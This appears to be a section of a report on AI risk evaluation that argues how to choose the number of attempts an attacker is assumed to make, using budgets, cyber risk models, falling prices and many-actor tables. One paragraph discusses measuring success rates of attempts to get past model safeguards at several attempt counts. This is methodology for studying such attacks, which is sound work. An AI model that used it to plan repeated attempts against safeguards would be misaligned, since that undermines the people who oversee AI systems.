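An evaluator can fix the amount of money or computing instead of k, and let the agent use it in any way. Wei and colleagues did this when they allowed eight hours on one chip. The agent could use its budget for a few long attempts or many short ones, as a real attacker would. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures to cyber evaluations because criminals are more likely to adopt AI if it makes an attack cheaper. They cite a 2024 analysis by METR in which AI agents cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do.

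A budget in dollars suits offline software work best. It isn't much use where time or detection sets the limit, since $30,000 of computing can't make three weeks of cell growth happen in two. An evaluation can account for these limits by penalizing each failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest that testers could lose a large amount of time for every wrong answer they submit, because a novice who acted on it would suffer a setback. The testers would then choose how many tries were worthwhile, so k would be a result of the test rather than an assumption.

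*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends reporting results at several attempt counts, chosen before testing begins. Choosing the counts in advance prevents evaluators from picking whichever looks best afterwards, and reporting several lets readers with different actors in mind use the same data. The paper also recommends stating how similar the attempts were, what counted as success and whether testing stopped at the first success, since each of these changes the curve of success rate against number of attempts. These recommendations concern attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but they apply equally well to agent runs.

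Few developers publish enough data to compare models at the number of attempts a threat model assumes. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed ten leading models and found published single-attempt success rates for attacks on seven of them, but 100-attempt rates for only two. Models can look more or less alike depending on the number of attempts measured. Success rates of 1% and 5% per attempt differ fivefold, but after 100 independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 63% and 99%.

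Even with a curve of success rate against number of attempts, someone has to decide which number applies, and success rates at high numbers of attempts are expensive to measure. If a developer publishes results for one, ten and 100 attempts without specifying an actor, readers have to make that decision themselves, and they may know less about the costs than the developer.

Choosing a very large k as a deliberate worst case avoids these judgements. If a model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, and a fall in prices is less likely to overturn the result. For a private copy of a program, a few thousand attempts may even be realistic. But if attempts are independent and p is above zero, a large enough k brings the chance of at least one success close to 100%. Using a huge k for every step therefore makes a model that needs 50 tries look as dangerous as one that needs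 two, and assumes that laboratory work can be repeated as easily as software attempts.

The best approach is to derive a separate number of attempts, k, for each step from a named actor's money, time and risk of detection, and to publish a curve covering values above and below it. A fixed k remains useful for comparing models. A very large k should be used only for steps that the actor can repeat cheaply and in private, with some way to recognise success.

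### Attempts in risk models

Some researchers have built the number of attempts into a wider estimate of harm. The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues calculate expected annual losses as

actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Each attempt here is a complete attack. Multiplying in this way suits crimes such as ransomware, where each success causes separate damage, so 200 attacks do about twice as much harm as 100. It suits a single catastrophe less well, because a second success may add little harm. There, the analyst needs the chance of at least one success.

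Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps within each attack. When more than one technique can complete a step, they distinguish between an actor who can try all of them (OR) and one who has to pick one (CHOICE). With two independent techniques that each work 30% of the time, the chance of completing the step is 51% under OR and 30% under CHOICE. Assuming two attempts at the physical step instead of one makes the same difference.

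Retries within a step affect the threat models' results only if the experts allow for them when they estimate the chance of success. The experts give one probability for each tactic, covering every time the attacker uses it during the attack. The annual count of complete attacks doesn't include retries within a step. The researchers measure AI capability by the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can complete in a single try. A harder task that the model solves once in 20 runs doesn't count, even though an attacker with a private copy could run the model 20 times.

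In the models, AI does relatively little to increase attempts per actor. This increase was not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The explanations included a higher risk of detection by law enforcement and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. A small effect is plausible for complete attacks on live targets, but the evidence is weak because most of the estimates came from an AI model simulating several experts. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario. For quantities such as the number of actors, the AI's estimates were up to 70% lower than theirs.

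### Falling prices and uncertain budgets

Any k that depends on price will go out of date. Xiao and colleagues measured a two-thirds fall in tokens per smart-contract exploit. After a fall of that size, a fixed budget would buy three times as many attempts if the price per token stayed the same. An analyst can state the budget, price and date along with k so that others can recalculate it later.

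Cheaper attempts raise the risk only until another limit applies. Suppose the actor in the earlier example can afford 20 digital attempts and two physical ones, for a 33% chance of success. If digital attempts become ten times cheaper, the chance rises to 51%. If they become ten times cheaper again, it stays at 51% because the physical step is now the limit. A model's success rate at a fixed budget can also rise just because computing became cheaper. This is a real increase in risk, but comparing the models themselves also requires their success rates at a fixed k.

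Budgets are guesses, and experts seem to be worse at guessing quantities like these than probabilities. Murray and colleagues consulted nine experts, who disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage in dollars than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement is a reason to calculate k from prices and working time wherever possible, instead of asking experts for it directly.

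How much an error in the assumed budget matters depends on the step. If the actor has $1,000 instead of $30,000, the chance of solving Irregular's encryption challenge, which succeeds in 1.7% of runs, falls only from almost 100% to 99%. For the challenge that costs $40.18 a run, it falls from almost 100% to 64%. For a step that succeeds once in 10,000 runs at $3.81 each, it falls from 55% to 3%. An analyst can therefore try a low and a high budget first, and refine the estimate only if the two lead to different conclusions.

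When the plausible number of attempts varies widely, the analyst should average the chances of success rather than the numbers of attempts. Suppose an actor is equally likely to have 10 or 190 attempts at a step with a 5% success rate. The chance of success is 40% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, for an average of 70%. Using the average of 100 attempts would give 99%.

### Many actors and many tries

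How attempts are divided among people affects the risk to society as a whole when a pathway has more than one step, as the earlier example with success rates of 5% and 30% shows. It makes no difference for a single step with independent attempts. With a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 99% whether 100 people try once or one person tries 100 times.

| Actors | Digital attempts each | Physical attempts each | Chance that anyone completes both steps |
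|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 92% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 51% |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 99.9% |

In the first three rows, the actors have the same total number of attempts at each step, but the danger is greater when one person makes them all. That person can complete the digital step once and then keep trying the physical one. If 100 people each try both steps once, most of those who succeed at one step fail at the other.

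The last two rows show why a low k for laboratory work doesn't make the overall risk low. Two physical attempts limit one actor to a 51% chance of success, but ten actors with separate laboratories have 20 attempts between them, so a threat model that describes only one actor would leave out this added risk.

Differences in ability can reverse the comparison. Suppose one person in ten succeeds at a step in half of their attempts and everyone else always fails, so the average success rate is again 5%. One person chosen at random has only a 10% chance of success, even with 100 attempts, but if 100 people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If the obstacle lies in the AI model they all use, neither more people nor more attempts will help.

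Murray and colleagues combine the number of actors and the number of attempts into a single measure of how much AI increases the volume of attacks. This works for estimating how many attacks to expect, but an analyst estimating the chance of completing a pathway needs to keep the two numbers separate.

Someone who completes a digital step may also publish the result, which lets everyone else start from the physical step. If the 100 people who each have one try shared their results this way, the chance that at least one completed the pathway would rise from 78% to 99%. Physical products are much harder to share, since each person still has to obtain or make their own.
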